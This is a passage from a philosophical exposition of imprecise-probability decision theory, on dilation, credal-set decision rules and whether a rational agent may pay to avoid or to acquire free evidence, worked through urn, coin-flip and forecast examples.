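Pedersen and Wheeler reply to both groups that dilation requires the agent's evidence to leave open some dependence between the two events. They think the best-known examples seem paradoxical because of an equivocation about independence. The coin is independent of G, so it is easy to assume that it is also independent of whether there is a match. Under a function with q = 0.9, however, heads makes a match very likely and tails makes it very unlikely. The agent was sure that the probability of a match was 0.5 only because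 it did not know how the coin had landed. Once it learns this, it is still uncertain about G.

Dilation can also come from a poor description of what the agent knows. Suppose two events each have a probability of 0.5 and the model doesn't specify how they are related. The probability that both occur can then be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the probability of one given the other can be anything from 0 to 1, and learning about either event dilates the probability of the other. If the events are heads on two separate fair coins, the agent knows that the probability of both is 0.25, and adding this to the model removes the dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation improper if the credal set misrepresents what the agent knows about how the events are related, and proper otherwise.

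The remedy for improper dilation is to correct the credal set. In proper dilation, conditioning seems to describe the agent's position accurately, since the agent does not know how the result bears on the event. The agent must still decide whether to accept such evidence when it is free. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out that this loss of precision conflicts with Ramsey and Good's result that free evidence is worth having before a final choice.

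### Two urns with unknown contents

Bradley and Steele show the conflict by changing what the agent knows in their urn example. Urns X and Y still hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in all, but the agent has no idea how the colors are divided between the urns. The coin toss and the bet are unchanged: black wins 3, white loses 1, and declining pays 0.

Let x be the probability of black if the marble comes from X. Since the urns share ten black marbles, the probability of black from Y is 1 − x. The two probabilities average 0.5 whatever x is, so the bet is worth exactly 1 and is the only permissible option under all four rules.

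If the agent learns that the urn is X, the probability of black becomes x, which could be anything from 0 to 1. (With ten marbles, x can only be a multiple of 0.1, but Bradley and Steele use the whole interval and note that this doesn't affect the result.) The bet is then worth 4x − 1, which ranges from −1 to 3. If the urn is Y, the bet is worth 3 − 4x, which has the same range. Whichever urn it is, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance now permit both betting and declining. Gamma-maximin now permits only declining, because declining guarantees 0 and the bet might be worth −1.

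Dilation has this effect only because the new range includes 0.25, the probability of black at which the bet breaks even. Suppose the agent knew that each urn held at least three black marbles. Learning the urn would still dilate the probability of black, from 0.5 to a range of 0.3 to 0.7. But the bet would be worth at least 0.2 after either result, so every rule would still permit only betting.

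Bradley and Steele next add a fee for not learning. They assume sophisticated choice, so an agent who uses Gamma-maximin foresees that it will decline the bet whichever urn it hears about, and learning is worth 0. If it pays the fee, it will take the bet, for a net value of 1 minus the fee. Gamma-maximin therefore requires it to pay any fee below 1. With a fee of 0.9, it gives up nine tenths of the bet's value to avoid hearing which urn the coin picked. Bradley and Steele note that the evidence is better than free, since an agent who accepts it saves the fee.

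The agent could also plan to learn the urn and bet regardless, which is worth 1 under every function. An agent who applied Gamma-maximin to whole plans would prefer this plan to paying any fee. But as with the 60% test, an agent who chooses step by step cannot count on carrying it out.

### What learning is worth under maximality

Maximality permits both betting and declining after either result, so Bradley and Steele again collect every value that learning could have under each function in the credal set. They call one member of the set Mrs. Black, who is certain that all the black marbles are in X. By her reckoning, a bet after X wins 3 and a bet after Y loses 1, while declining gives 0 in either case. Each urn has a probability of 0.5. Taking one value from each pair in every possible way gives

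0.5 × {3, 0} + 0.5 × {−1, 0} = {−0.5, 0, 1, 1.5}.

The four numbers correspond to the four ways in which the agent might act after learning. Other members of the set value the same four courses differently:

| What the agent does after learning | All black marbles in X | Five black marbles in each | All black marbles in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets either way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bets only if the urn is X | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
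| Bets only if the urn is Y | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Declines either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paying not to learn is worth 1 minus the fee under every function. It would exclude learning only if it were worth more than the highest number in every column. The highest number is never below 1, so paying cannot exclude learning at any fee above zero. Learning would exclude paying only if the lowest number in every column were above 1 minus the fee. The lowest number in Mrs. Black's column is −0.5, so the fee would have to be more than 1.5.

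Up to that point, maximality permits the agent either to pay or to learn. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires an agent to avoid free evidence. In the urn example, E-admissibility permits the same choices as maximality, and so does interval dominance if we take the range for learning to be the whole interval from −0.5 to 1.5.

| Rule, applied step by step | Permissible after learning the urn | Paying a fee not to learn |
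|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | decline | required below 1, excluded above 1 |
| Maximality | bet, decline | permitted up to 1.5, never required |
| E-admissibility | bet, decline | permitted up to 1.5, never required |
| Interval dominance | bet, decline | permitted up to 1.5, never required |

The three permissive rules are more lenient than Gamma-maximin in one respect about avoiding evidence. An agent who pays 1.2 to avoid learning the urn is left with a bet worth −0.2, although it could have learned the urn, declined the bet and got 0. Gamma-maximin rules out this payment. Maximality permits it because the agent might, after learning, bet in the case where Mrs. Black expects to lose and decline in the case where she expects to win. An agent who was sure it would decline either way would not have this justification for paying more than 1.

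### Two problems with a coin flip

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined two sequential problems of this sort in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008). In both, the agent can see the result of a coin flip before choosing. In the first, Gamma-maximin rejects an option that pays the agent to learn the result, but Kadane and his co-authors say E-admissibility does not reject it.

The matching example shows how Gamma-maximin can lead to such a verdict. Pedersen and Wheeler let the agent choose between a bet that wins 1 if there is a match and loses 1 if there is not, and a sure loss of 0.5. Before the coin lands, the bet is worth exactly 0, so it is the only permissible option. After heads or tails, the bet is worth anything from −0.8 to 0.8. An agent who follows Gamma-maximin then takes the sure loss, because −0.5 is better than the bet's lowest value, −0.8. The agent foresees this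 and refuses to look at the coin, even though looking is free.

Now suppose someone offers the agent 0.2 to look. If it accepts, it will still take the sure loss and end up with −0.3. If it refuses, it takes a bet worth 0. The agent therefore turns down the payment, and it would turn down any payment below 0.5.

Under E-admissibility, both the bet and the sure loss are permissible once the coin has landed. After heads, the bet is at least as good as the sure loss when q is 0.25 or higher, and worse when q is lower. After tails, the dividing line is at 0.75. The agent need not take the sure loss, so the argument for rejecting the payment under Gamma-maximin does not apply. Pedersen and Wheeler state that, in general, E-admissibility permits an agent to refuse free evidence but never requires the agent to do so.

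The second problem is less favourable to E-admissibility, which in this case also permits the agent to end up with an outcome worth 0.05 when 0.10 was available. Bradley and Steele describe this problem as similar to their case of the two urns. A different pair of payoffs in the matching example gives the same two figures. Suppose the bet wins 1.10 if there is a match and loses 0.90 if there is not, and the alternative is a sure gain of 0.05. Before the coin lands, the bet is worth

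0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.10

under every function, so the agent has to take it. After either result, the bet is worth anything from −0.70 to 0.90, and the sure gain becomes E-admissible. An agent who looks at the coin may therefore take 0.05 after heads and 0.05 after tails. It ends up with 0.05 for certain, although it could have had a bet worth 0.10 by not looking, or by looking and betting anyway.

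No single function recommends taking the sure gain of 0.05 both times, because the sure gain is best after heads only if q is at most 0.475, and after tails only if q is at least 0.525. An agent who takes it both times follows one expert on the committee after heads and a different one after tails. Step-by-step choice allowed the same thing in the 60% test, when it permitted the agent to act against the result. E-admissibility applied to whole plans would exclude taking the sure gain both times, since no single function recommends that plan.

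### Who makes the later choice

Good's theorem applies to each member of the committee separately, so every member seems to favour learning in the first problem, where it comes with a payment. A reasonable rule should respect a unanimous preference, which suggests that E-admissibility should require the agent to learn, not merely permit it.

Bradley and Steele reject this argument. As with the 60% test, the members agree only on what each would want if that member alone made the later choice, and no single member makes it. Mrs. Black would like to learn the urn if she could then bet on X and decline on Y. She has less reason to want it if Mr. White, who is certain that all the black marbles are in Y, may get his way once the urn is known. Bradley and Steele say that Seidenfeld overlooks this in some remarks in a 2004 paper comparing Gamma-maximin with E-admissibility, though they add that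 the remarks are not central to the paper. More broadly, Seidenfeld holds that cases of dilation give us a reason to reject Gamma-maximin, not dilation.

We can test the objection on the matching bet with a payment of 0.2 for looking. If one member made the later choice, looking would be worth 0.2 for every q between 0.25 and 0.75, since that member would bet after either result. Outside that range it would be worth more, up to 0.35 at q = 0.1 or q = 0.9. Refusing is worth 0, so if each member imagines being in charge, they all favour looking by at least 0.2, and refusing would not be permissible.

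If the committee makes the later choice, each member has to consider four possibilities, with the payment included:

| What the agent does after looking | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets either way | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bets only after heads | −0.45 | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| Bets only after tails | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Takes the sure loss either way | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Under every function in the set, the best of the four is above 0 and the worst is below 0, so by Bradley and Steele's standard, neither looking nor refusing rules out the other. The claim that E-admissibility does not reject the payment therefore still holds despite the objection, but only in the sense that the agent may accept the payment and may also turn it down. The agent may turn down any payment up to 0.65, because it might later take the sure loss after heads and bet after tails, which is worth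 −0.65 without the payment under a function with q = 0.9. Gamma-maximin requires the agent to accept any payment above 0.5.

The strength of the objection depends on how closely a single person resembles a committee. Members of a real committee can outvote one another, and none of them can promise how the vote will go. A person with a credal set might be able to decide now that she will follow the same probability function after heads as after tails. If she can rely on that decision, she may be able to rule out the two mixed rows and the last row of the table. But E-admissibility doesn't require her to make this decision, and it permits her to follow another function after the coin lands.

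Pedersen and Wheeler mention a second rule for choosing among the E-admissible options, which is to take the one with the highest expected utility under the least informative probability function. In the matching example, that function has q = 0.5, and under it the agent bets after both heads and tails. Looking at the coin is then worth 0.2 in the first problem, so the agent accepts the payment. In the second problem, the agent gets the bet worth 0.10 whether or not it looks, and never settles for 0.05. Pedersen and Wheeler say that E-admissibility with this addition always respects the value of free evidence. Whenever the agent's credal set leaves the choice open, the added rule has the agent treat G as having probability 0.5, which is the probability that the principle of indifference would have given G from the start.

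## Whether a rational agent may refuse free evidence

Good's theorem supports the principle that no rational agent pays to avoid free evidence. The urn and coin-flip cases bring this principle into conflict with the view that rational beliefs can be imprecise. Bradley and Steele state the conflict as three claims:

1. Paying to avoid free evidence is irrational.
2. Imprecise beliefs, represented by a credal set, can be rational.
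3. Every plausible decision rule for credal sets sometimes permits an agent to pay to avoid free evidence.

If the payment is irrational and every plausible decision rule sometimes permits it, an agent with imprecise beliefs has no rational way to choose. That contradicts the claim that imprecise beliefs can be rational, so at least one of these three claims must be false.

Bradley and Steele keep Good's definition of free evidence, which makes sense whatever rule the agent uses. The conflict would disappear if evidence counted as free, by the standards of a decision theory, only when nobody who follows that theory would pay to avoid it. But no theory could then permit paying to avoid free evidence, so calling the payment irrational would no longer criticise anything.

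### Permitting the payment without requiring it

Bradley and Steele give up the claim that paying to avoid free evidence is always irrational, though they admit its appeal, since a sensible person who expected free evidence to be unhelpful would surely accept it and ignore it. Grünwald and Halpern argue that ignoring information is sometimes the better policy, but that is no reason to pay for ignorance if the agent can ignore what it learns. An agent who chooses step by step may not be able to ignore it. Under Gamma-maximin, such an agent declines the bet once it knows the urn, whatever it intended beforehand.

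Bradley and Steele propose replacing the original principle with the requirement that refusing free evidence, with or without a fee for refusing, is never the only permissible choice. For an agent who maximises expected utility with one probability function, this requirement is no weaker than the original. Such an agent ranks all its options, so if learning is always permissible, it is always at least as good as refusing, and any fee makes refusing worse. For an agent with a credal set, the two principles are not equivalent.

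Maximality satisfies the weaker principle, and the proof applies Good's theorem to each member of the credal set. Take any function P in the set. After each result Eₖ, some option is best under P conditioned on Eₖ. Call that option aₖ. By Good's theorem, with every expected utility calculated under P,

Σₖ P(Eₖ) · EU(aₖ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ).

The left side is what learning would be worth if P alone governed the later choice. That choice depends on the whole credal set, but aₖ is still permissible after Eₖ because P conditioned on Eₖ belongs to the new set and no other option does better under it. The agent might therefore take aₖ after each Eₖ, so the highest value that learning could have under P is at least as great as any value the agent could get under P by refusing.

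Refusing excludes learning only if, under every function, the lowest value of refusing exceeds the highest value of learning. The argument shows that this holds under no function, and a fee only lowers the value of refusing, so learning is always maximal.

The same reasoning covers E-admissibility. Option aₖ is E-admissible after Eₖ because it maximizes expected utility under P conditioned on Eₖ. Learning is then permissible if refusing does not beat it under at least one function in the set, and refusing does not beat it under any of them. The reasoning fails at an earlier step for Gamma-maximin, which may exclude aₖ. After urn X, for example, Mrs. Black's best option is to bet, but Gamma-maximin permits only declining.

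The proof assumes member-by-member conditioning, precise utilities and a later decision that is not a sequence of choices. It also depends on comparing the lowest value of one option with the highest value of another. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) describes a different comparison, which treats learning as the set of options the agent might later take. A set A excludes a set B only if every option in B is worse, under every function, than some option in A, and every option in A is better, under every function, than some option in B.

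In the urn case, this method represents learning as a set of two options: betting, worth 1, and declining, worth 0. It represents paying a fee δ to avoid learning as a set with one option, worth 1 − δ. Learning excludes paying only if even declining is worth more than 1 − δ, so the agent may pay up to 1. Bradley and Steele's method permits payments up to 1.5 because it also counts the courses of action in which the agent bets on one urn and declines on the other. Neither method requires the agent to pay.

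Philosophers dispute whether that is good enough. In Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld's second coin-flip problem, an agent may settle for 0.05 when it could have had 0.10, and they see no justification for this permission. The weaker principle is also very easy to satisfy, since even a rule that permitted every option in every problem would satisfy it. Satisfying it is therefore little reason to favor a rule.

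Bradley and Steele answer that no plausible rule for credal sets does better. They are right that being free to make a bad choice is less serious than having to make it. But an agent who pays can defend itself only by saying that it might have chosen badly after learning. That defence is reasonable when a committee will vote on the choice, but odd when the agent will make the choice itself.

### Ranking every option or keeping independence

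Someone who finds it unacceptable for a rational agent to refuse free evidence could conclude that beliefs should be precise. Bradley and Steele regard this as a last resort, but they mention that the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein disagree. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's 2009 article critically assesses research on ambiguity aversion (the preference for known odds in Ellsberg's urn).

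The dispute is over which axiom of expected utility theory an agent with imprecise beliefs should give up. An agent who follows maximality or E-admissibility gives up ordering, the requirement to rank all options from best to worst, while one who follows Gamma-maximin gives up independence.

Seidenfeld devised a decision tree in 1988 that shows how giving up independence can disadvantage an agent. The version here uses the numbers from the three-option example. If a fair coin lands tails, the agent receives g. If it lands heads, the agent receives either f or h. The agent can wait and choose between f and h after seeing the coin, or pay a fee to choose before the toss.

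Suppose the agent uses Gamma-maximin. If it waits and the coin lands heads, it will take h. Waiting therefore gives it an even chance of h or g, whose lowest expected utility is 0.325. If it chooses before the toss, it prefers an even chance of f or g, whose expected utility is 0.5 under every function. The agent must therefore pay any fee below 0.175 to avoid learning the result of the toss before it chooses.

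Any other reversal of this kind has the same effect. If the agent prefers A to B, but prefers a mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C, it will foresee taking A once it learns the relevant fact, so it will pay something to commit itself to the mixture with B. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* reports a similar 1988 argument by Peter Wakker, in which the mixture depends on whether some event occurs.

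Under E-admissibility, f and h are both permissible after heads in Seidenfeld's tree. By Bradley and Steele's method, the agent may pay up to 0.175 to choose before the toss, but it may also wait. Under Gamma-maximin the limit is the same, but the agent must pay rather than wait. Bradley and Steele therefore prefer to give up ordering. They add that a theorem by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton (1993) effectively rules out a theory that accepts imprecise beliefs, ranks all options and never leads an agent to avoid information.

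The problem can also arise when beliefs are precise. Ye gives an example based on Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which allows an agent with precise probabilities to give extra weight to bad outcomes and so violate independence.

| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

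The agent in the example starts from a lottery's worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. This gives

Lottery 1: 0 + 1 × (1/2)² + 1 × (1/6)² ≈ 0.28

Lottery 2: −1 + 1 × (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.14

so without further information it takes lottery 1. It can find out for free whether the actual state is state 3. If it is, both lotteries pay 0. If it isn't, the agent's valuations become about 1.11 for lottery 1 and 1.22 for lottery 2, and it switches to lottery 2. Finding out first therefore leaves it with the payoffs of lottery 2 in every state. It values those payoffs at 0.14 now, half the value of lottery 1, so it refuses the information.

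Even an agent with precise beliefs who maximises expected utility can have a reason to refuse free evidence, such as the uncertainty about updating that Neth describes. Ye discusses another exception, in which the agent always conditions on its evidence but cannot tell from it exactly what that evidence is.

The example is a clock without markings, whose single hand points in one of four directions, numbered 1 to 4 around the dial. Timothy Williamson introduced the clock, and Arif Ahmed and Bernhard Salow added two bets. One pays 0.4 if the hand is at an even number and loses 0.6 otherwise, and the other does the same for odd numbers. The agent may take either bet or neither. Before looking, it gives each position a probability of 1/4, so each bet has an expected value of −0.1 and it takes neither.

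From a distance, the agent can see only that the hand is at its true position or at one of the two next to it. If the hand is at 1, the agent learns that it is at 4, 1 or 2. It doesn't learn that this is all it has learned, since then it could work out that the hand is at 1. Two of the three positions are even, so after conditioning it values the bet on even at about 0.07 and takes it. But 1 is odd, so the agent loses 0.6. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, and an agent that foresees this should pay not to look.

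These exceptions weaken the case for precise beliefs. A single probability function does not guarantee Good's conclusion unless the agent also satisfies independence, is certain to condition and gets evidence that makes clear what it has learned. The case for precision is more persuasive against Gamma-maximin, which can require the agent to pay even when the last two conditions hold. Against E-admissibility and maximality, it must assume that an agent should not even be permitted to pay.

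### Reflection and trust in one's informed self

Other philosophers look for the fault in how the agent's present beliefs relate to the beliefs it expects to have later. A reflection principle requires the two to agree. In the usual version for single probabilities, if an agent supposes that its better-informed self will give an event a probability of 0.7, it should give the event the same probability on that supposition. An agent who is certain to condition satisfies this principle.

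An obvious extension to credal sets, which Molinari calls Value Reflection, replaces the single probability with a range. Molinari recounts how White used it against imprecise beliefs. In the matching example, the agent knows that its probability for a match will range from 0.1 to 0.9 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Value Reflection therefore requires the agent to adopt that range now, although the agent knows that the probability of a match before the coin lands is exactly 0.5.

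Nilanjan Das (2023) traces the conflict over free evidence to inquiries in which the agent's update rule violates a weak reflection principle. In those inquiries, norms that judge each choice by the agent's beliefs when it is made can make gathering free evidence irrational. Das proposes a norm that also covers how choices at different times fit together, and an agent who follows it always has reason to gather the evidence. Ye describes the proposal as restricting Good's conclusion to agents who follow a particular decision rule. Das therefore restores the conclusion for agents with credal sets only if rationality includes such a norm.

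Molinari instead rejects Value Reflection. The principle compares only the ranges, which don't show how the beliefs in the matching example differ after heads and after tails. Every function gives a match the same probability as the unknown event G after heads, but the same probability as the absence of G after tails. A principle that compares whole credal sets, which Molinari calls Identity Reflection, avoids this problem, because supposing that one will have the credal set that follows heads is the same as supposing that the coin lands heads.

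But Identity Reflection is too demanding as a general account of deferring to experts. Suppose there are three possible states and three scientists, and each scientist gives a different state a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Someone who wants to defer to whichever scientist is the most accurate cannot satisfy the principle. If the first scientist is the most accurate, the state that scientist favors must be the actual one, so its probability on that supposition is 1 rather than the scientist's 0.8.

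Molinari's own principle, Strong Total Trust, defines trust in terms of desirable bets. A bet is desirable for an agent if its expected utility is positive under every probability function in the agent's credal set. An agent trusts an expert in this sense if, for every bet, the agent finds the bet desirable on the supposition that the expert does.

An agent who conditions each probability function in its set on the evidence always trusts its informed self. If a result would lead the informed self to find a given bet desirable, every function conditioned on that result gives the bet a positive expected utility. If the agent supposes only that some such result will occur, each function's expected utility for the bet is a weighted average of those positive numbers, so it is also positive. The proof assumes finitely many possibilities, each with a positive probability under every function, and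 an observation with exactly one true result. It assumes nothing about how to choose in a decision tree.

Trust has a practical consequence when there are two options. Suppose a sealed box contains g if the informed self definitely prefers g, and f otherwise. An agent with a range of 0.25 to 0.75 who can run the 80% test should prefer the box to f. The box yields 1 whenever the test is right, so it is worth 0.8 under every function, while f is never worth more than 0.75.

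The urn case shows that this has little bearing on dilation. Once the agent knows the urn, the bet is worth anything from −1 to 3. The agent trusts its informed self completely, but that self has no definite preference between betting and declining, so a box will always contain whichever of the two it contains by default.

Molinari accepts that an agent who defers in this way may still pay to avoid free evidence. The result therefore shows that agents value evidence in a different sense from Good's. It does answer the objection that conditioning a credal set leads to beliefs the agent should distrust in advance. The objection that the agent may pay to avoid evidence needs a separate answer, which must address what the agent will do with those beliefs.

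### Keeping to a plan

An agent that can rely on itself to carry out a plan has little reason to pay to avoid free evidence. Instead of paying a fee and then taking some option *a*, it could accept the evidence and take *a* whatever the result, which saves the fee in every state. Maximality, E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin therefore all exclude the payment when the agent applies them to whole plans, and can permit it only when the agent chooses step by step.

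Interval dominance is the exception, because it does not compare plans under the same function. In the three-option example, paying 0.01 to avoid the 60% test and then taking f is worth between 0.24 and 0.74. Interval dominance permits this plan because 0.74 exceeds 0.6, the highest value that any plan guarantees. Yet running the test and taking f regardless of the result is better by 0.01 under every function.

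Ye defends a more general principle about resolute agents, who are certain to follow whichever available plan was best before the evidence came in. On this principle, they should prefer the more informative of two free observations. Good's conclusion is a special case, because declining to look counts as the least informative observation.

The argument has two steps, and the first shows that better evidence makes more plans available. Ye compares a weather forecast that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 80% of the time. Anyone who follows the better forecast carries an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones, and no way of using the other forecast achieves this. The reverse is possible. To get the results of the 80% forecast from the better one, the agent can take the umbrella with probability 7/8 when the forecast is rain and 1/8 when it is dry. On rainy days, it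 then carries the umbrella with probability

0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8,

and the same calculation for dry days gives 0.2. Ye counts one observation as more informative than another if the agent can imitate the second by adding random noise to the first, but not the other way round.

The second step is that having more plans does no harm if the agent judges them all by the standard it had before looking at the evidence. For rules that permit several options, Ye requires only that an impermissible option stay impermissible when more options are added. All four rules for credal sets meet this condition.

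The principle also covers evidence like the clock's. Ye describes a version in which the agent correctly identifies what it has seen with probability 0.8. Betting on the basis of conditioning is then worth −0.4, while making the opposite bet each time is worth 0.2, so an agent who can commit to the opposite bets has a reason to look. The agent need not be certain that it will update correctly, because a device could carry out the plan for it. Resoluteness therefore also deals with the kind of uncertainty that Neth describes.

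Ahmed and Salow earlier proposed a different replacement, that a rational agent makes its action depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so for free. Ye objects that this principle does not require an agent to look at free evidence even in ordinary cases, because an agent who decides immediately has already made its action depend on the answer to some trivial question, such as which way a double-headed coin will land.

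Ye's argument restores Good's conclusion for resolute agents but does not address whether rational agents must be resolute. The usual objection to resoluteness is that it can require people to act against their preferences at the time of choice. Defenders of resoluteness reply that abandoning a plan leaves a person worse off by their own standards, and some add that an agent is one person who exists over time. On the opposing view, an agent is closer to a series of momentary selves with separate interests, and an earlier self's plan has no authority over a later self.

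The objection applies much more strongly to Gamma-maximin than to E-admissibility or maximality. After learning the urn, a resolute agent who uses Gamma-maximin has to bet even though its rule permits only declining. An agent who uses E-admissibility may either bet or decline, so it can carry out a plan to bet without violating its rule. More generally, Huntley and Troffaes's fourth condition implies that if every probability function gives each result a positive probability, a plan permissible under E-admissibility or maximality never includes an option that the rule would exclude once the result is known. Resolute agents who use these two rules therefore only let an earlier plan settle a choice that their beliefs leave open.

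The agent still needs a reason to follow its plan, since its rule would also permit departing from it. One reason is the same as for refusing to swap g for f after giving up f⁺. A series of choices, each permissible by itself, can leave the agent with something worse under every function than what it could have had. Paying a fee for fear of one's own later choices is a loss of that kind, which an agent can avoid by remembering the plan and sticking to it. A real committee whose membership may change before the result arrives cannot rely on its plan in this way, so its members might reasonably vote to pay the fee.

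## What price may be paid for evidence

An agent that keeps to its plans has little reason to pay to avoid evidence, but it usually has to pay to get it. It must decide whether the result of a test, a survey or a clinical trial is worth the price. If the agent has a credal set, there is often a range of prices at which it may either buy the evidence or do without it.

Suppose buying the evidence lowers the agent's utility by the same amount, c, in every outcome. The agent chooses a whole plan, which specifies whether to buy the evidence and what to do after each result.

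### Required, optional and excluded prices

Iskandar leaves open what evidence is worth under rules that return a set of options, but under E-admissibility the definitions alone determine the prices. For a probability function P in the credal set, let W(P) be the expected utility of the best plan that uses the evidence, before subtracting the price. Let N(P) be the expected utility of the best option without the evidence. The ordinary value of information under P is then

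V(P) = W(P) − N(P).

Under P, the best plan that buys the evidence at price c is worth W(P) − c. When V(P) ≥ c, and only then, this plan does at least as well under P as every plan that doesn't buy. So some plan that buys is E-admissible exactly when V(P) ≥ c for at least one P in the credal set. Likewise, some plan that doesn't buy is E-admissible exactly when V(P) ≤ c for at least one P in the set.

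Let low(V) and high(V) be the lowest and highest values of V(P) over the credal set, which make up the range of values. If the credal set includes its boundary, so that V reaches both, then

- when c < low(V), the agent must buy the evidence;
- when low(V) ≤ c ≤ high(V), the agent may buy it or not;
- when c > high(V), the agent must not buy it.

In the committee picture, the agent must buy the evidence if every expert would pay the price, must not buy it if none would, and may do either if they disagree. Each expert judges a whole plan, including the choices made after the result, so Bradley and Steele's question about who will make the later choice does not arise.

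### The price of the 80% test

In the three-option example, following the result of the 80% test is worth 0.8 whatever the probability p of state 1. It is also the best way to use the test under every function in the credal set, because p never goes above 0.75 or below 0.25. Without the test, the best option is worth p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The value of the test is therefore

V(p) = 0.8 − max(p, 1 − p).

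The value of the test runs from 0.05 at either end of the credal set to 0.30 in the middle. At a price of 0.04, following the result is worth 0.76 under every function, which is more than f or g is worth under any of them, so the agent must buy the test. At a price of 0.20, following the result is worth 0.60. This is best if p is between 0.4 and 0.6, but f is better above that range and g is better below it, so the agent may buy the test or not.

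The other rules give different upper limits:

| Rule | Must buy | May buy or not | Must not buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.30 | above 0.30 |
| Maximality | below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.40 | above 0.40 |
| Interval dominance | below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.40 | above 0.40 |
| Gamma-maximin | below 0.40 | at 0.40 only | above 0.40 |

Gamma-maximin gives a single price because it gives each plan a score. The best guarantee is 0.8 with the test, compared with 0.4 from option h without it, so the agent pays any price below the difference of 0.4.

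### Why some rules allow a higher price

At a price of 0.35, following the result leaves 0.45. No expert on the committee would pay this much, since either f or g is worth at least 0.5 at every value of p. But maximality excludes the purchase only if a single rival is better under every function, and none is. f is worth less than 0.45 when p is below 0.45, g is worth less than 0.45 when p is above 0.55, and h is never worth more than 0.4. So maximality permits the purchase for the same reason it permits h when there is no test. Interval dominance permits it too, because no option guarantees more than 0.45.

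Gamma-maximin goes further and requires the agent to pay 0.35, which is more than the test is worth under any function in the set. A defender can reply that this agent would choose h without the test, and that following the result beats h by exactly 0.40 under every function. The values in the range are lower because they compare the test with f or g, which the agent would not choose. A price of 0.40 is therefore reasonable if choosing h without the test is reasonable. Anyone who thinks Gamma-maximin is too cautious in choosing h will also think it makes the agent pay too much for the test.

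Allowing a coin toss removes the disagreement about the upper limit. Tossing a fair coin between f and g is worth 0.5 under every function, so once it is an option, maximality and interval dominance both exclude buying the test at any price above 0.30. The coin toss also raises the best guarantee without the test from 0.4 to 0.5, which lowers the Gamma-maximin price to 0.30. The upper limit under E-admissibility stays at 0.30, because the coin toss is never better than both f and g. The lower limit for the three set-valued rules stays at 0.05.

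The agent may pay the extra 0.10 for protection against unknown odds, which it could also get for free by tossing a coin. But the coin protects the agent only if the agent abides by the toss, and under Gamma-maximin it would want to switch to h as soon as the coin landed.

In general, an agent who can mix plans in any proportions has the same upper limit on price under maximality as under E-admissibility, provided the credal set is convex and includes its boundary. This follows from Schervish and colleagues' theorem about mixtures. If the price is above high(V), no plan that buys the evidence is E-admissible. The theorem implies that each such plan is worse than some mixture of E-admissible plans under every function in the set.

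If there is no coin, the intermediate rule that Jansen and colleagues proposed permits buying the test at a price between 0.30 and 0.40 when a function that ranks buying above f is close enough to one that ranks buying above g. At a price of 0.35, the first function must have a p of at most 0.45 and the second a p of at least 0.55. The closest such functions differ by 0.1 on each of the two states, so the agent may pay 0.35 if ε, its limit on the total difference, is at least 0.2. In general, the highest permitted price is 0.30 + ε/4, up to a maximum of 0.40.

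### Other tests and other fallbacks

The 80% test is unusual in that one plan is the best way to use it under every function in the set. Less accurate tests separate the rules more clearly:

| Accuracy | Range of values | Highest price under E-admissibility | Under maximality | Under interval dominance | Gamma-maximin price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 to 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
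| 70% | 0 to 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

None of the three set-valued rules requires the agent to pay anything for the 60% or 70% test, because a function with p = 0.75 recommends f whatever the result. Gamma-maximin requires the agent to buy the 60% test at any price below 0.20 and the 70% test at any price below 0.30. The agent must therefore pay 0.15 for the 60% test if that is its price, although the test is worth at most 0.10 under any function.

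Interval dominance permits some odd purchases, such as paying 0.35 for the 60% test and then taking f regardless of the result. This plan is permitted because it could be worth as much as 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40, and no other plan guarantees more than that. Yet taking f without the test is better by 0.35 under every function. Mixing options only partly solves the problem, since it lowers the highest permitted price to 0.25.

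The upper limit on the price stays the same or rises as the rule changes from E-admissibility to maximality to interval dominance, because each rule permits every plan that the previous one permits. If the credal set includes its boundary, the Gamma-maximin price is among the prices that maximality leaves optional, because at that price the best plans with and without the evidence tie under Gamma-maximin and both are maximal.

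In these tests, the Gamma-maximin price is the highest of the prices at which maximality leaves the purchase optional, but it can also be the lowest. In Huntley and Troffaes's newspaper tree, maximality left the purchase optional at prices from 0.58 to 1.58, and the Gamma-maximin price was 0.58. Taking the waterproof without a forecast already has a good guarantee, so an agent who wants a guarantee has less reason to pay for the forecast.

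The newspaper tree also has a gap between maximality and E-admissibility. Some function makes following the forecast worth 1.58 more than always taking the waterproof, and another makes it worth 1.58 more than always leaving it behind. No function does both, because the arbitrary tenth of the probability cannot all fall on correct dry forecasts and also all fall on correct forecasts of rain. If it is split evenly between them, each comparison favours the newspaper by

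0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1.33.

This is the newspaper's highest value under any function, so it is the highest price that E-admissibility permits. The limit is the same under maximality for a walker willing to decide about the waterproof by tossing a coin. The coin does not change the Gamma-maximin price, because always taking the waterproof has a better guarantee than the toss.

### The value under a rule and the range of values

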